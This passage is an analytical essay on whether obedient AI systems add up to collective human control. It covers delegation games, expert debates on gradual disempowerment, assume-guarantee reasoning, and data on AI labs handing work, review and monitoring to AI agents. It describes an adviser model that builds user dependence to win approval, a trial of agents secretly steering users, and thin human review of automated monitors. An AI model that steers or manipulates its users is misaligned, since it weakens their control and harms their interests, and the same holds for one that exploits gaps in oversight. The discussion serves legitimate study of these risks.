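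Whether the insurers' AIs pass this test depends on which outcomes one compares. All ten firms prefer everyone keeping review to nobody keeping it. But when the first firm ends review, it gains 2 and the other nine lose 1 each, so the ten do not all oppose this step. The same is true of every later step. A rule that forbids only what everybody opposes would allow all ten steps, which together produce a result that everybody opposes. *Aligned with Whom?* allows a weaker standard of near-universal agreement, and opposition from nine of the ten firms might meet it.

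The answer also depends on which people one includes. If two corporations compete fiercely, each one's AI can be aligned with that corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers while taking customers from the other. Korinek and Balwit don't regard this as a failure at the national level, because the law allows competition that benefits consumers. A delegation game that included only the two corporations would count as a loss an outcome that society accepts, and one that included only Fish and colleagues' two pricing agents would count their high prices as a success.

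If operators cared about others as much as about themselves, the problem would disappear, because their AI would weigh the harm it did. The insurers could care less than that and still keep their reviewers. An insurer would only need to count a loss to another firm at more than two-ninths of a loss to itself, because the harm to the other nine would then outweigh its gain of 2. Rather than rely on altruism, Korinek and Balwit propose laws, taxes and social norms for operators, along with rules that apply directly to the AI systems. Such a rule might require an insurer's AI to keep human review even if the firm told it not to, and the AI would then no longer simply do what its principal wanted.

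### What the model leaves out

Delegation games measure welfare and not control, so the two passengers would still score an average of 4 if an authority assigned their routes and ignored their requests. The insurers do have some control. Any of them could order its AI to bring back the reviewers, and if all ten did, review would return everywhere. But they have no way to make that decision together, and the model can represent one only within its single number for collective capability.

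Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) models an economy with AI delegates and counts people's freedom as part of their welfare. A person's welfare depends on what they consume, their rights to make choices, and the institutions that govern delegation and manipulation, so losing a choice can make someone worse off even if they have as much to consume as before. Perrier proves that a competitive market is efficient in this broader sense, but only if every effect on people's autonomy has a price or is fixed in advance by a rule. The mistakes in the insurers' register have no price, so the theorem does not cover that case. Even in this model, control matters only as far as it affects welfare.

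Sourbut and colleagues' model also gives each principal exactly one agent. It therefore leaves out people who have no agent, such as the insurers' customers, unless the modeler adds them as principals whose agents have no choices to make. It does not cover principals with several agents or agents that answer to several people, such as a board of directors.

The principals can't act, either. They can't override an agent, change its instructions, complain, vote or sign a contract with one another. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that future work relax this assumption and the one-to-one pairing of principals with agents. The omission could make the model too pessimistic, because real people have remedies that might prevent the losses it describes. It could also make the model too optimistic, because the model can't represent the weakening of those remedies that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

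Both lemmas prove only that certain games exist. One such game is enough to refute the claim that obedient agents guarantee a good result, but it doesn't show that people are actually in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiments with pricing agents suggest that some markets do put sellers in such a game, and that language models can sometimes escape it at the customers' expense. The model doesn't address whether more capable AI would give people the same ability to cooperate, because it takes CC as given.

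## Whether truthful AI advisers would close the gap

The principals in a delegation game can only accept what their agents do, but real people can ask their AI systems where events are heading and then change their instructions. The strongest reply to the charge of fallacy is therefore that if people's AI systems obeyed them and told them the truth, people would learn that they were losing control while they could still act, and would use the same systems to prevent it.

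To close the gap, the argument needs the further premise that obedient systems also make good advisers. Intent alignment partly supports this premise, because a system trying to do what its principal wants will tell the truth to a principal who wants to hear it. The rest depends on whether people ask for advice, whether they act on it, and whether acting on it individually would help.

### Davidson's case

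In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson applies this reply to the few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies. If engineers solve alignment, these people can have truthful AI, and he expects them to want it, so they would know in advance if they were about to lose power. He also expects them to be able to prevent that loss, since they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. Governments can regulate companies, AI can help the leaders negotiate, and the leaders have the wealth and official powers to carry out their agreements.

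Davidson thinks that leaders who failed to agree could probably still sit out the competition. As a worst case, he imagines them retreating to a bunker while their AI systems fight a fierce economic or military contest. Afterwards the leaders would control whatever resources their systems held.

Davidson also thinks a gradual loss of influence is easier to deal with than an AI takeover or a coup, which people may notice too late to resist. People would see the gradual loss as it happened, understand it better than anyone can today, and have more capable AI to help them respond. He concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait.

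The argument that truthful advisers would close the gap assumes that people will still be able to respond effectively when the harm appears. Suppose human workers do 80% of the work in a country. A general strike would stop the economy, but they see no reason to call one. By the time AI does 90% of the work and they see a reason to strike, doing so would achieve much less, even if their advisers had always told them the truth.

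Davidson guesses, without giving a calculation, that the loss of all human power with alignment solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who put those other disasters at 20% would therefore put the loss of all human power at 2%, which is still a lot for a permanent catastrophe. People outside the few dozen can take no comfort from his guess, since rule by those few would be extreme concentration of power, one of the likelier disasters.

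Greenblatt made a similar argument in the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under various ways of governing a country or a company, and to choose another option if the AI systems predict that one would lead to all humans losing power. He added in passing that this might not hold for problems that require coordination.

### What "solved" means

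Kulveit told Davidson that gradual disempowerment doesn't need misalignment if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not terrible. He agreed that it does need misalignment if "aligned" means something much stronger, such as doing what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Davidson answered that even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

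The stronger meaning of "aligned" makes the conclusion almost true by definition, because a system that did what a wiser humanity wanted would not let humanity lose control against its wishes. The composition argument uses the weaker meaning, so the advisers in this reply have to work for people as they are.

In the same debate, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded to Christiano's argument against Critch that people who end up with a terrible outcome they could have avoided cannot have had aligned AI. Byrnes pointed out that people's wishes conflict. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years but also want to avoid thinking about unpleasant subjects or upsetting their colleagues today. An AI that respects the second wish is doing what its user wants, even if the user is miserable later. A developer could build an AI that always put the considered, long-term wish first, but Byrnes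 noted that it would then be changing its users' minds by design, and they would not really be in control of it.

### Who asks, and what the adviser may say

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask for advice and change course if the forecast was bad. Kulveit asked who "we" were. He imagined an ordinary citizen whose helpful and honest AI confirms that humanity is on course to lose power, and that only a massive reform of government would prevent this. The AI then offers some mental health tips and explains that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government are watching it.

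A law-abiding AI could still help citizens write to a newspaper, found a party or campaign to amend the constitution, which are the usual ways to reform a government in a working democracy. It would be less able to help if lawful methods had stopped working, or if officials stretched the meaning of "destabilise" to cover them. Duvenaud expects something close to this, with governments keeping the most capable models for themselves and denying citizens any that could organise a coup or an effective protest.

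An AI that refuses its user because of someone else's rules is not fully aligned with that user, so Kulveit's example also gives reason to doubt that people would get the advisers that the reply assumes. Greenblatt's proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* would help by legally requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models, so that these companies could compete to adapt the models to different users' interests. Users could then choose an adviser that did not answer to the developer, although governments could still restrict these companies.

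Davidson raised another objection to his own argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. Companies might be able to make truthful AI but choose not to sell it. Customers often prefer an AI that flatters them and their political side, and a truthful one might say embarrassing things about its maker. A company might not admit even to itself that it was making this choice, and then its own staff would lack truthful advice too. Governments might also want AI that justified what they were already doing.

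He still thought this unlikely to cause a disaster. An AI has to be truthful where customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. An AI company's employees also have strong reasons to want the truth, and the company could run a truthful model internally without selling it. The carry-over is the weak point, because a customer soon finds out whether a tax calculation was right but gets no such feedback on a forecast about who will hold power in thirty years.

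### Whether people would listen

Byrnes doubted that advice from AI would make people wiser than they already are. His example was Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have asked any of the world's best economists about price controls. They would all have told him that price controls would be bad for the country, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes saw no reason to expect a different result if Chávez had been able to choose among AI advisers.

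People may also ask the wrong question. Byrnes cited the American officials who blocked testing for Covid-19 early in the pandemic. He thought such officials were unlikely to ask an AI whether to make testing illegal, since anyone who asked would already know the answer. Junior officials would ask what the standard procedure was, and senior ones which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An obedient AI could answer both questions correctly without preventing the ban.

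Another participant compared a truthful AI's warnings to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, saying that governments have had detailed forecasts for decades and have still done too little. Someone replied by disputing how alarming the panel's forecasts are. Either way, the comparison is weaker for Davidson's few dozen leaders. Most of the harm from one country's emissions falls on other countries, whereas a president would personally suffer much of the loss if an AI system turned them into a figurehead.

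Greenblatt replied to such examples that not everyone has to listen to truthful AI advisers. He granted that some people would use AI to delude others and gain power, but he could not believe that very powerful people would ask for no advice before their own organisations deluded them. On this view, influence moves from people who ignore good advice to people who take it, and some humans stay in charge.

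In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gave the English aristocracy as an example of people who had power and could see what was coming. They owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly did not share in the enormous new wealth that followed. It isn't clear that this example counts against advisers, because a good one might have told a landowner in 1780 to invest his rents in cotton mills, and an aristocracy that took the advice would have done better.

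Good advice doesn't help people who have no way to act on it. A commenter who answered Davidson on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, whatever an AI adviser told them. The commenter suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws.

Duvenaud also offered a comparison in which the advisers are clever and entirely loyal. Some monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and a few humans earnestly represent their interests. The other humans run the economy and the government and keep bidding for the land or taxing it. The monkeys can't take part in creating the new wealth, so even those that own shares eventually have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud invited people to say where the comparison fails. Unlike the monkeys,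 humans start out owning nearly everything and writing the laws, including the tax laws.

### Accepting a risk with open eyes

The participant who had proposed the model of two rival teams, A and B, thought that taking advice would be too slow, because once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that spends hours or weeks letting people reach an informed decision will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt replied that people can let an aligned AI run the company without taking part in its decisions, as long as humans decide what to do with the profits.

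He then reworked the model. Two AI companies, A and B, are level on average, but B may start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and only the leader ends up with power. Only B cares whether humans stay in charge. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as A's does and let the humans decide later how to use it, so B has almost a 50% chance of winning. If alignment is unsolved, B spends a month on it, which leaves B ahead in only a third of cases. Greenblatt gave B a 50% chance of solving alignment in that month, so its overall chance of winning falls to one in six.

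He thought the disagreement was largely about whether safety requires a one-time sacrifice or a continuing one. The other participant expected a continuing one. For example, even an aligned AI might tell its principal that it could build a successor that had only a 90% chance of being aligned but would ensure victory if it was. The participant expected people to accept the offer, with nobody deceiving them and the AI obeying them.

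The risk grows when many people accept it. Suppose ten rivals each build such a successor, and each successor has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a single misaligned system can harm everybody, each rival has knowingly accepted a 10% risk but faces a 65% risk. A truthful adviser would report the 65% too, but it would also have to say that a rival who refused alone would still face a risk of about 61% from the other nine and would give up the chance of winning.

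### When information changes the game

The ten insurers that ended human review face the same difficulty. A truthful adviser would tell each firm that all ten were heading for a loss of 7, and that ending review would still leave the firm 2 better off whatever the others did. Each firm would then foresee the loss, but its best choice would still be to end review.

Better information can change that choice if the firms deal with each other repeatedly and can check on one another. Suppose each firm promises to keep review but will end it on finding that another has cheated. A firm that secretly ends review gains 2 a month until the others notice and end theirs, after which it loses 7 a month. If nobody cheats, each firm's total for the year is 0.

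| Months before the others notice | What the cheat gains or loses over a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 77 = −75 |
| 6 | 12 − 42 = −30 |
| 9 | 18 − 21 = −3 |
| 10 | 20 − 14 = +6 |

Cheating is profitable if it takes ten months to detect. An AI that inspected every firm's claims records might detect it in one month, which would make cheating ruinous even though the monthly payoffs hadn't changed. The firms also need to expect their dealings to continue, because a firm that knew the arrangement would end in December could cheat safely that month.

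Davidson describes competition between leaders as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which allows a stable agreement. The same game also allows a stable failure to agree, since a leader who expects the others to race does best by racing. The argument is weakest when one state could gain a permanent lead by breaking an agreement for a few months, because the others would have no later round in which to retaliate.

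Checking AI systems may be harder than checking claims records. Davidson, arguing against his own view, supposed that one country's AI wanted to verify that another country's AI would keep a promise. The first AI might have to inspect all of the second's code and training data, in case its makers had hidden or faked something. The second country would refuse, because it would have to inspect the first country's AI to be sure that AI would not pass its secrets home.

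Fish and colleagues' tests of pricing agents give some evidence that AI systems can keep rivals cooperating, though at customers' expense. The leaders Davidson describes might likewise use good advice and reliable inspection to keep power among themselves.

### An adviser that makes itself needed

Both sides of the debate assume that people remain free to ignore advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines how that freedom could shrink. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't find the way without it.

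In his model, a person follows the advice in a given round with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes from round to round:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman measures a person's power by what they could secure for themselves if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. He proves that this power never increases as ε grows, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone. In his simplest example, a person working alone always chooses a hard task worth 1, and the adviser can steer them towards an easy one worth 0, so the value they can be sure of is 1 − ε per round.

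The adviser receives a reward each round for the user's approval, which increases with reliance because users who already defer to it question it less. It can either give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds dependence. With Oberman's numbers, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round, and the first one raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, a message sent in the first round adds about 0.097 in discounted later approval, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser never sends one. A 16th round raises the gain to about 0.102, which is enough for the adviser to send it.

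If the session has no limit and reliance never fades, the formulas imply that the adviser would build dependence until the person followed it about 47% of the time. A safety test at launch would miss this because reliance starts at zero and no single message has much effect. Ending each session early and wiping the adviser's influence removes the incentive, while a fixed cap on influence limits how much the person can lose from then on. Both measures also restrict helpful advice, and neither reverses what the adviser has already caused.

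The adviser in Oberman's model seeks approval, whereas the intent-aligned adviser in Davidson's argument would care whether its user wanted to become dependent. The model therefore applies mainly to products that companies train on users' ratings. It also leaves out the most useful thing people do with advice, which is to learn from it and form their own plans, and Oberman did not test it on real users. Still, even a person who does very well by following a benevolent adviser has less to fall back on if the adviser changes.

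Oberman notes that his results cover one relationship at a time. Officials would have to set and maintain the limit on an adviser's influence, and they would be using advisers too. He leaves open whether such a limit could hold for a whole civilisation, the question Kulveit and colleagues raise.

### What would move the dispute

Davidson and Greenblatt have the stronger argument about surprises. If truthful AI is available and the people in charge ask it, a loss of control that depends on nobody noticing becomes much less likely. They also make a fairly strong case that some people would keep power, because a few informed people with a great deal to lose would only have to protect their own interests. To rebut that case, Kulveit has to be right that presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they appear to run, and so could not act on good advice.

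The reply is much weaker when applied to collective control. Advising billions of people separately doesn't give them a way to decide together, and Greenblatt himself made an exception for problems that require coordination. The critics' premises are stronger on such problems, at least until somebody shows that AI makes it easier to check and enforce promises between rivals.

The answer depends partly on whether companies sell advisers that give unwelcome forecasts on questions customers can't check, and whether leaders who receive such forecasts change course when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The heads of several AI companies said in September 2026 that the industry was moving too fast, so they did not lack the information. A binding agreement on the pace of development, with inspections that rival companies or governments accepted, would be good evidence for Davidson's view. If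 they refused affordable inspections that protected their secrets, that would count against it.

Duvenaud is unsure whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Researchers could test this by repeating the same simulated arms race with increasingly capable advisers, and recording how often the parties reached an agreement and how long it lasted.

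## Conditions under which individual control adds up

Truthful advice, wide access, self-interest and rival laboratories are all candidates for the bridging premise. Each covers part of the gap between individual and collective control, and the case with almost no gap helps show which part they leave uncovered.

### One principal

If one person, Ada, were the principal of every capable AI system in the world, and they all did what she wanted, control over each system would almost amount to control over all of them together, because nobody else's wishes would compete with hers. The systems could still coordinate badly. Two of them might file and look up her papers by date when sorting by subject would suit her better, and neither could improve matters by switching alone. Ada could fix this by telling both to switch, whereas two strangers' assistants have nobody who can instruct them both.

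It follows from Ada's case that Ada controls what happens. This satisfies human rule, the reading on which some human or other controls each important decision, but it gives no one else any control. The composition inference would be sound if one person had all the machines, but hardly anyone who makes the inference has that in mind.

The single principal can also be a group. If a parliament instructed every AI system, and could agree on the instructions, voters would have collective control to the extent that the parliament did what they wanted. The problem would then be controlling the parliament, and whoever captured it would control all the AI systems. A firm with a clear chain of command works in a similar way on a smaller scale, which may be why the inference from individual to collective control seems natural to people who run organisations.

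### Six bridging premises

When many principals answer to nobody in common, obedience leaves at least six things open. Each corresponds to a premise that a defender of the inference could add:

- *Human direction*: every consequential decision has a person who actually directs it.
- *Representation*: the people whom a decision affects are among the principals, or somebody acts for them.
- *Contained side effects*: effects on others are small in total, or those who cause them pay for them.
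- *Settled conflicts*: people's aims are compatible, or people accept a procedure for deciding between them.
- *Reversal in time*: people can see the overall result and undo it before it becomes permanent.
- *Survival of the careful*: those who keep humans in control do not lose out to those who stop.

A person who signs off on a decision directs it only if they understand the choice well enough to answer a bad proposal differently from a good one. A surgeon who operates through a robot meets this standard, because the instruments move only as her hands do. A bank manager who approves 400 loans a day on an AI's recommendation probably doesn't, since an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests a test in which an inspector slips deliberately flawed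 proposals in among the real ones and counts how many the person in charge rejects. American airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests probably make reviewers look more careful than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Representation can fail even when the principals decide fairly among themselves. Farmers who jointly own an irrigation system might vote on how its AI should share out the river. The AI could do exactly what they decided and dry up the estuary where other people fish. Giving each fisher an assistant wouldn't help unless the farmers had some reason to listen to it. An investigator could list everyone the decision affects, trace how each of them could get an instruction changed, and look for a case where someone did. Small children and people not yet born can't get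 instructions changed themselves, so the investigator would also have to judge whether anyone speaks for them properly.

Side effects have to be judged by their total. A household whose AI switches on the water heater at midnight, when electricity gets cheaper, adds 2 kilowatts to the load on the grid, which no operator would notice. If the systems in a million homes do the same, they add 2 million kilowatts within a minute, roughly the output of two large power stations. A trial in any single home would find nothing wrong. The operator could solve the problem by charging more as the load rises, and the same obedient systems would then spread the heating over the night. This works only because the operator has the authority to set a price and knows roughly how much trouble an extra kilowatt causes. It would not work if the side effect were that other people lose political influence, because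 nobody knows what to charge for that.

Some aims don't conflict. Neighbours who like different music can both have their way by wearing headphones. But if two towns share a dam, one may want the gates shut to fill its reservoir while the other wants them open to water its fields. Two obedient AI systems with access to the gates might keep reversing each other's actions. A water court could settle the matter, provided that the losing town's AI complies. The best evidence that such a procedure works is a case in which a powerful party lost and still complied. An AI that aimed only to do what its town wanted might look for a way round the ruling, unless the town itself wanted to honour it. So either the principals have to respect the procedure, or the AI systems have to put the procedure above their principals' wishes, which goes beyond intent alignment and partly conflicts with it.

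Reversal in time depends on adding up delays:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is permanent

Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A response that takes under three hours is fast enough for a fault that needs a week to do lasting harm, but far too slow for a program that copies itself to other computers in ten minutes. On 6 May 2010, the futures exchange acted in time by using a rule that people had agreed on beforehand.

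Switching a system off may not undo what it did. A hospital can turn off its scan-reading AI in a minute, but if it stopped training radiologists ten years ago, nobody will be there to read the scans. The hospital could check whether its staff can still read them by working without the AI one day a month.

Firms that keep people in charge can lose most of their share of the economy without shrinking. Suppose they grow by 5% a year while other firms grow by 15%, and the other firms start with a tenth of the economy. The faster-growing firms would have just over half of it after 25 years and about 91% after 50. Human control of each firm is more likely to add up to human control overall where a rule binds every firm. An airline can't undercut its rivals by flying large passenger jets without pilots, because regulators forbid all airlines to do it.

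Pistillo and colleagues explain why firms might grow faster without people. If AI can do 90 hours of a 100-hour project thirty times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 3 and the project takes 13 hours, with the AI waiting for people during 10 of them. Automating those 10 hours as well would cut the project to about 3.3 hours, making it almost four times faster. A firm therefore gains more from removing its remaining people when it has already automated most of its work. Anthropic has reported a similar share of waiting in practice, with sessions with its model, Claude, spending around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

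### How engineers reason from parts to a whole

Software engineers have a well-developed method, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, for proving that a program never does some harmful thing by reasoning about its parts. They prove something about each component on stated assumptions about the others, and then prove the assumptions. This avoids examining every state the program can reach, of which there could be up to 10³⁰ in a program with ten components of a thousand states each.

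They write the basic claim as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), it is true if every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest rule covers two components and has two premises:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A has P.
- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ makes A hold, whatever else is in the system.

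The conclusion is that M₁ and M₂ together have P. Engineers say that proving the second premise *discharges* the assumption.

For example, M₁ could be a pump that fills a 100-litre tank, and P the property that the tank never overflows. Once a minute the pump reads a sensor, and if the reading is below 80 litres, it adds up to 15 litres. Suppose the sensor is never wrong by more than 4 litres. Then the true level is below 84 when the pump starts and below 99 when it stops, so the tank can't overflow. The engineers still have to test the sensor, because if it can be wrong by 10 litres, the true level could be almost 90 when the pump starts and almost 105 when it stops. The proof about the pump would still be correct, but the tank could overflow.

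A demonstration that an AI system obeys its principal needs the bridging premises to support the conclusion that humanity stays in control, just as the proof about the pump needs the claim about the sensor. The composition inference goes wrong by leaving those premises out.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a version of this rule is sound and complete for programs that communicate with one another. Soundness means that the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Completeness means that if the whole system has the property, some assumption exists that lets engineers use the rule to prove it. By analogy, someone who is right that humans will keep control in a world of obedient AI should be able to write down what they are assuming about the rest of that world. However, the completeness proof uses the second component itself as the assumption, so in the worst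 case the assumption might be no simpler than a full description of everything else.

The basic rule doesn't allow components to rely on each other, but AI systems that serve different people often would. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study a small case in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe result is that both choose 1. The agents are like two delivery robots at a bridge that can bear only one of them. If each robot may cross only when crossing is safe whatever the other does, neither ever crosses. If the second promises to stay off, the first can cross safely.

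Relying on promises becomes risky when agents rely on each other's. "Each robot keeps its promise as long as the other does" remains true if both break their promises and the bridge collapses. Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the whole set of promises at once. The promises together have to imply the safety goal, and the check has to show that no combination of permitted actions can break any of them. Earlier methods put the agents in a fixed order and let each rely only on the promises of those before it.

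### Where the parallel breaks down

To reason this way about AI and human control, engineers would need a contract for each system that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. People have begun to write these for single agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. Its contract assumes that another service gives it valid information about its spending limit, and guarantees that it will pay out only within that limit. If the service sends the wrong limit, the agent may pay too much without breaking its contract. The proposed monitor rates each contract *fail*, *active* or *idle*, with *idle* ranked highest. A contract whose assumption has permanently failed can no longer be broken, so the monitor rates it *idle*. A thousand agents could therefore all avoid a *fail* verdict while most of their assumptions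 were false.

Engineers would also need to state exactly what property they want the whole to have, and "humans stay in control" is hard to state exactly. A proof that the world's AI systems will always produce a particular result would show a *lack* of control if people later wanted a different one. The property has to be that the systems bring about whichever of the available options people choose. Logicians can state claims of this type formally. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to what a coalition of agents has a strategy to achieve, which can break one huge model into several smaller ones. But this method starts from a formal model of the system, and nobody has one of a society.

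Assumptions about other people's AI systems are also harder to verify than assumptions about a sensor. The engineer who designs the tank wants both components to work and can inspect them. In an economy, each system has a different owner, who may gain by breaking an assumption that others rely on and may refuse to let them inspect the system. The agents that Adalat and colleagues study have no such motive because they share one team objective. Some assumptions would be about people, who can't prove how they will act in the future.

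Even for a single agent, the guarantees are only probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three checks. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The first check tests whether the robot's plan fits the instruction and the rules, the second whether conditions in the building allow it, and the third whether the robot's movements stay within safe limits. Each check depends on the one before it having worked. The plan might pass the first check, and the second might then cancel the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there.

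If each check works 99% of the time, the chance that all three work is at least 100% minus three times 1%, or 97%. The same arithmetic guarantees nothing for a thousand systems that each keep their contracts 99.9% of the time, because their chances of failure add up to 100%. If the failures are independent, the chance that every system keeps its contract is about 37%. A society can survive some broken contracts, so this figure doesn't mean that people would lose control. But a result that depends on every system behaving needs far more reliable systems than one that tolerates some failures.

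Bensalem and colleagues also leave two important problems open. The first is that the probabilities come from past behaviour and may become inaccurate when conditions change, as they would in a market where every agent adapts to the others. The second is how to extend the method to many agents, which they call the most important unfinished business in the field.

### Which premises are needed

Collective control doesn't require all six premises. Voters could give up human direction of thousands of decisions a day by letting an AI set every traffic light in a city, and still control the traffic as long as they could change what the system aimed for. They would also still be in control if they knowingly voted for an airport that disturbed some of them, even if the side effects were neither small nor compensated.

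Some combinations are enough, though for different conclusions:

| What holds in addition to obedience | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|
| One person is the principal of every system | That person |
| Each decision has a human who directs it, and nothing more | Some human for each decision, but perhaps nobody for the combined result |
| Everyone has an AI, side effects are negligible and aims are compatible | Everyone, without any joint decision |
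| Everyone affected has representation, people accept a procedure for conflicts, and they can see and reverse the result | People together, for as long as the procedure keeps its force |

The third row covers matters such as what people read in the evening. If everyone's taste changed, each person would tell their own assistant, and the overall pattern would change without anyone having to coordinate. Individual control adds up to collective control here because, as with "wooden" in the transfer test, the arrangement of the parts makes no difference. Much of private life is like this, but little of the economy and almost nothing in military affairs is.

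The combination in the last row comes close to the definition of collective control, so it is unsurprising that it suffices. It is more useful for showing what obedience contributes. Obedient systems would help a working legislature, provided that their principals follow the law or the law applies to the systems directly, but they would do nothing to create one where none exists.

The two routes aren't independent, because where side effects are large, an authority like the one in the last row has to set the charges. Zuckerberg's plan for personal agents relies mostly on the other route. Free access would give nearly everyone an AI, and giving defenders more computing power than attackers might protect careful people, but neither would provide a procedure for settling conflicts.

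The survival of careful firms matters more over time than at any one moment. If an electorate can see careful firms losing ground and can pass a rule for all firms, it can protect them itself, so the argument doesn't need to assume that they will survive on their own. That assumption becomes necessary if the electorate's power depends on the careful firms, for instance because they are the ones that still employ people and pay wages the state can tax.

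Sourbut and colleagues model four problems, which are alignment and capability for single agents and alignment and capability for the group. They write that solving all four is in general necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. That supports the view that obedience alone isn't enough, although they define good outcomes in terms of welfare, not control.

If the inference is treated as probabilistic, its premises are less likely to all hold than any one of them is. Someone who gives representation, an accepted procedure and reversal in time an 80% chance each would give all three about a 51% chance if they were independent. They probably aren't, since a government that works tends to provide all three and a failing one may provide none, so the chance of all three could be close to 80%.

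### How far people still direct AI work

Human direction has the most recent figures of the six premises, because AI companies have delegated much of their own work to AI and published some measurements. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without humans). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

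Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so in roughly two-thirds of it Claude did large parts of the task under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

These figures are Anthropic's own, drawn from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work that AI has done. More generally, evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this evidence, because Anthropic plans to give evaluators from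 several organisations access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Pistillo and colleagues use the term *handoff* for delegating AI research to AI agents, and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Companies have almost finished handing over the first part. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agents' work for each day of human work.

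Companies are also handing over review to automated systems. An automated monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines records of the work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which people look at about 50. From these numbers, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most one record in a million. For OpenAI's coding agents, they estimate that people reviewed between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records.

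Those fractions may be less alarming than they look. Most of the billion decisions were presumably trivial, and checking them all at a minute each would take around 100,000 people a working month. The estimate also covers only dedicated safety review. Engineers read a lot of AI-written code in the course of their work, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. It matters more whether the few cases that reach people are the right ones. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by planting faults for them to find, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

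People still make the decisions, at least formally. Pistillo and colleagues find that humans set the broad direction of research and make the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. Their summary is more pessimistic, inferring from the 26% figure for Claude that companies are increasingly handing over even safety assessments and deployment decisions. That figure is weak evidence, because a person still supervises and approves the work that Claude "leads". They have stronger evidence in a project at Anthropic where AI agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

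An outside assessment by METR, a Berkeley research organisation that measures AI capabilities, supports this. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He also said that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which makes it harder for others to check.

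It is less clear whether people who approve decisions are directing them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't report how many would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An agent that secretly steers its user is disobedient, but people who follow a hidden recommendation that often may be equally ready to accept an honest one without thinking about it.

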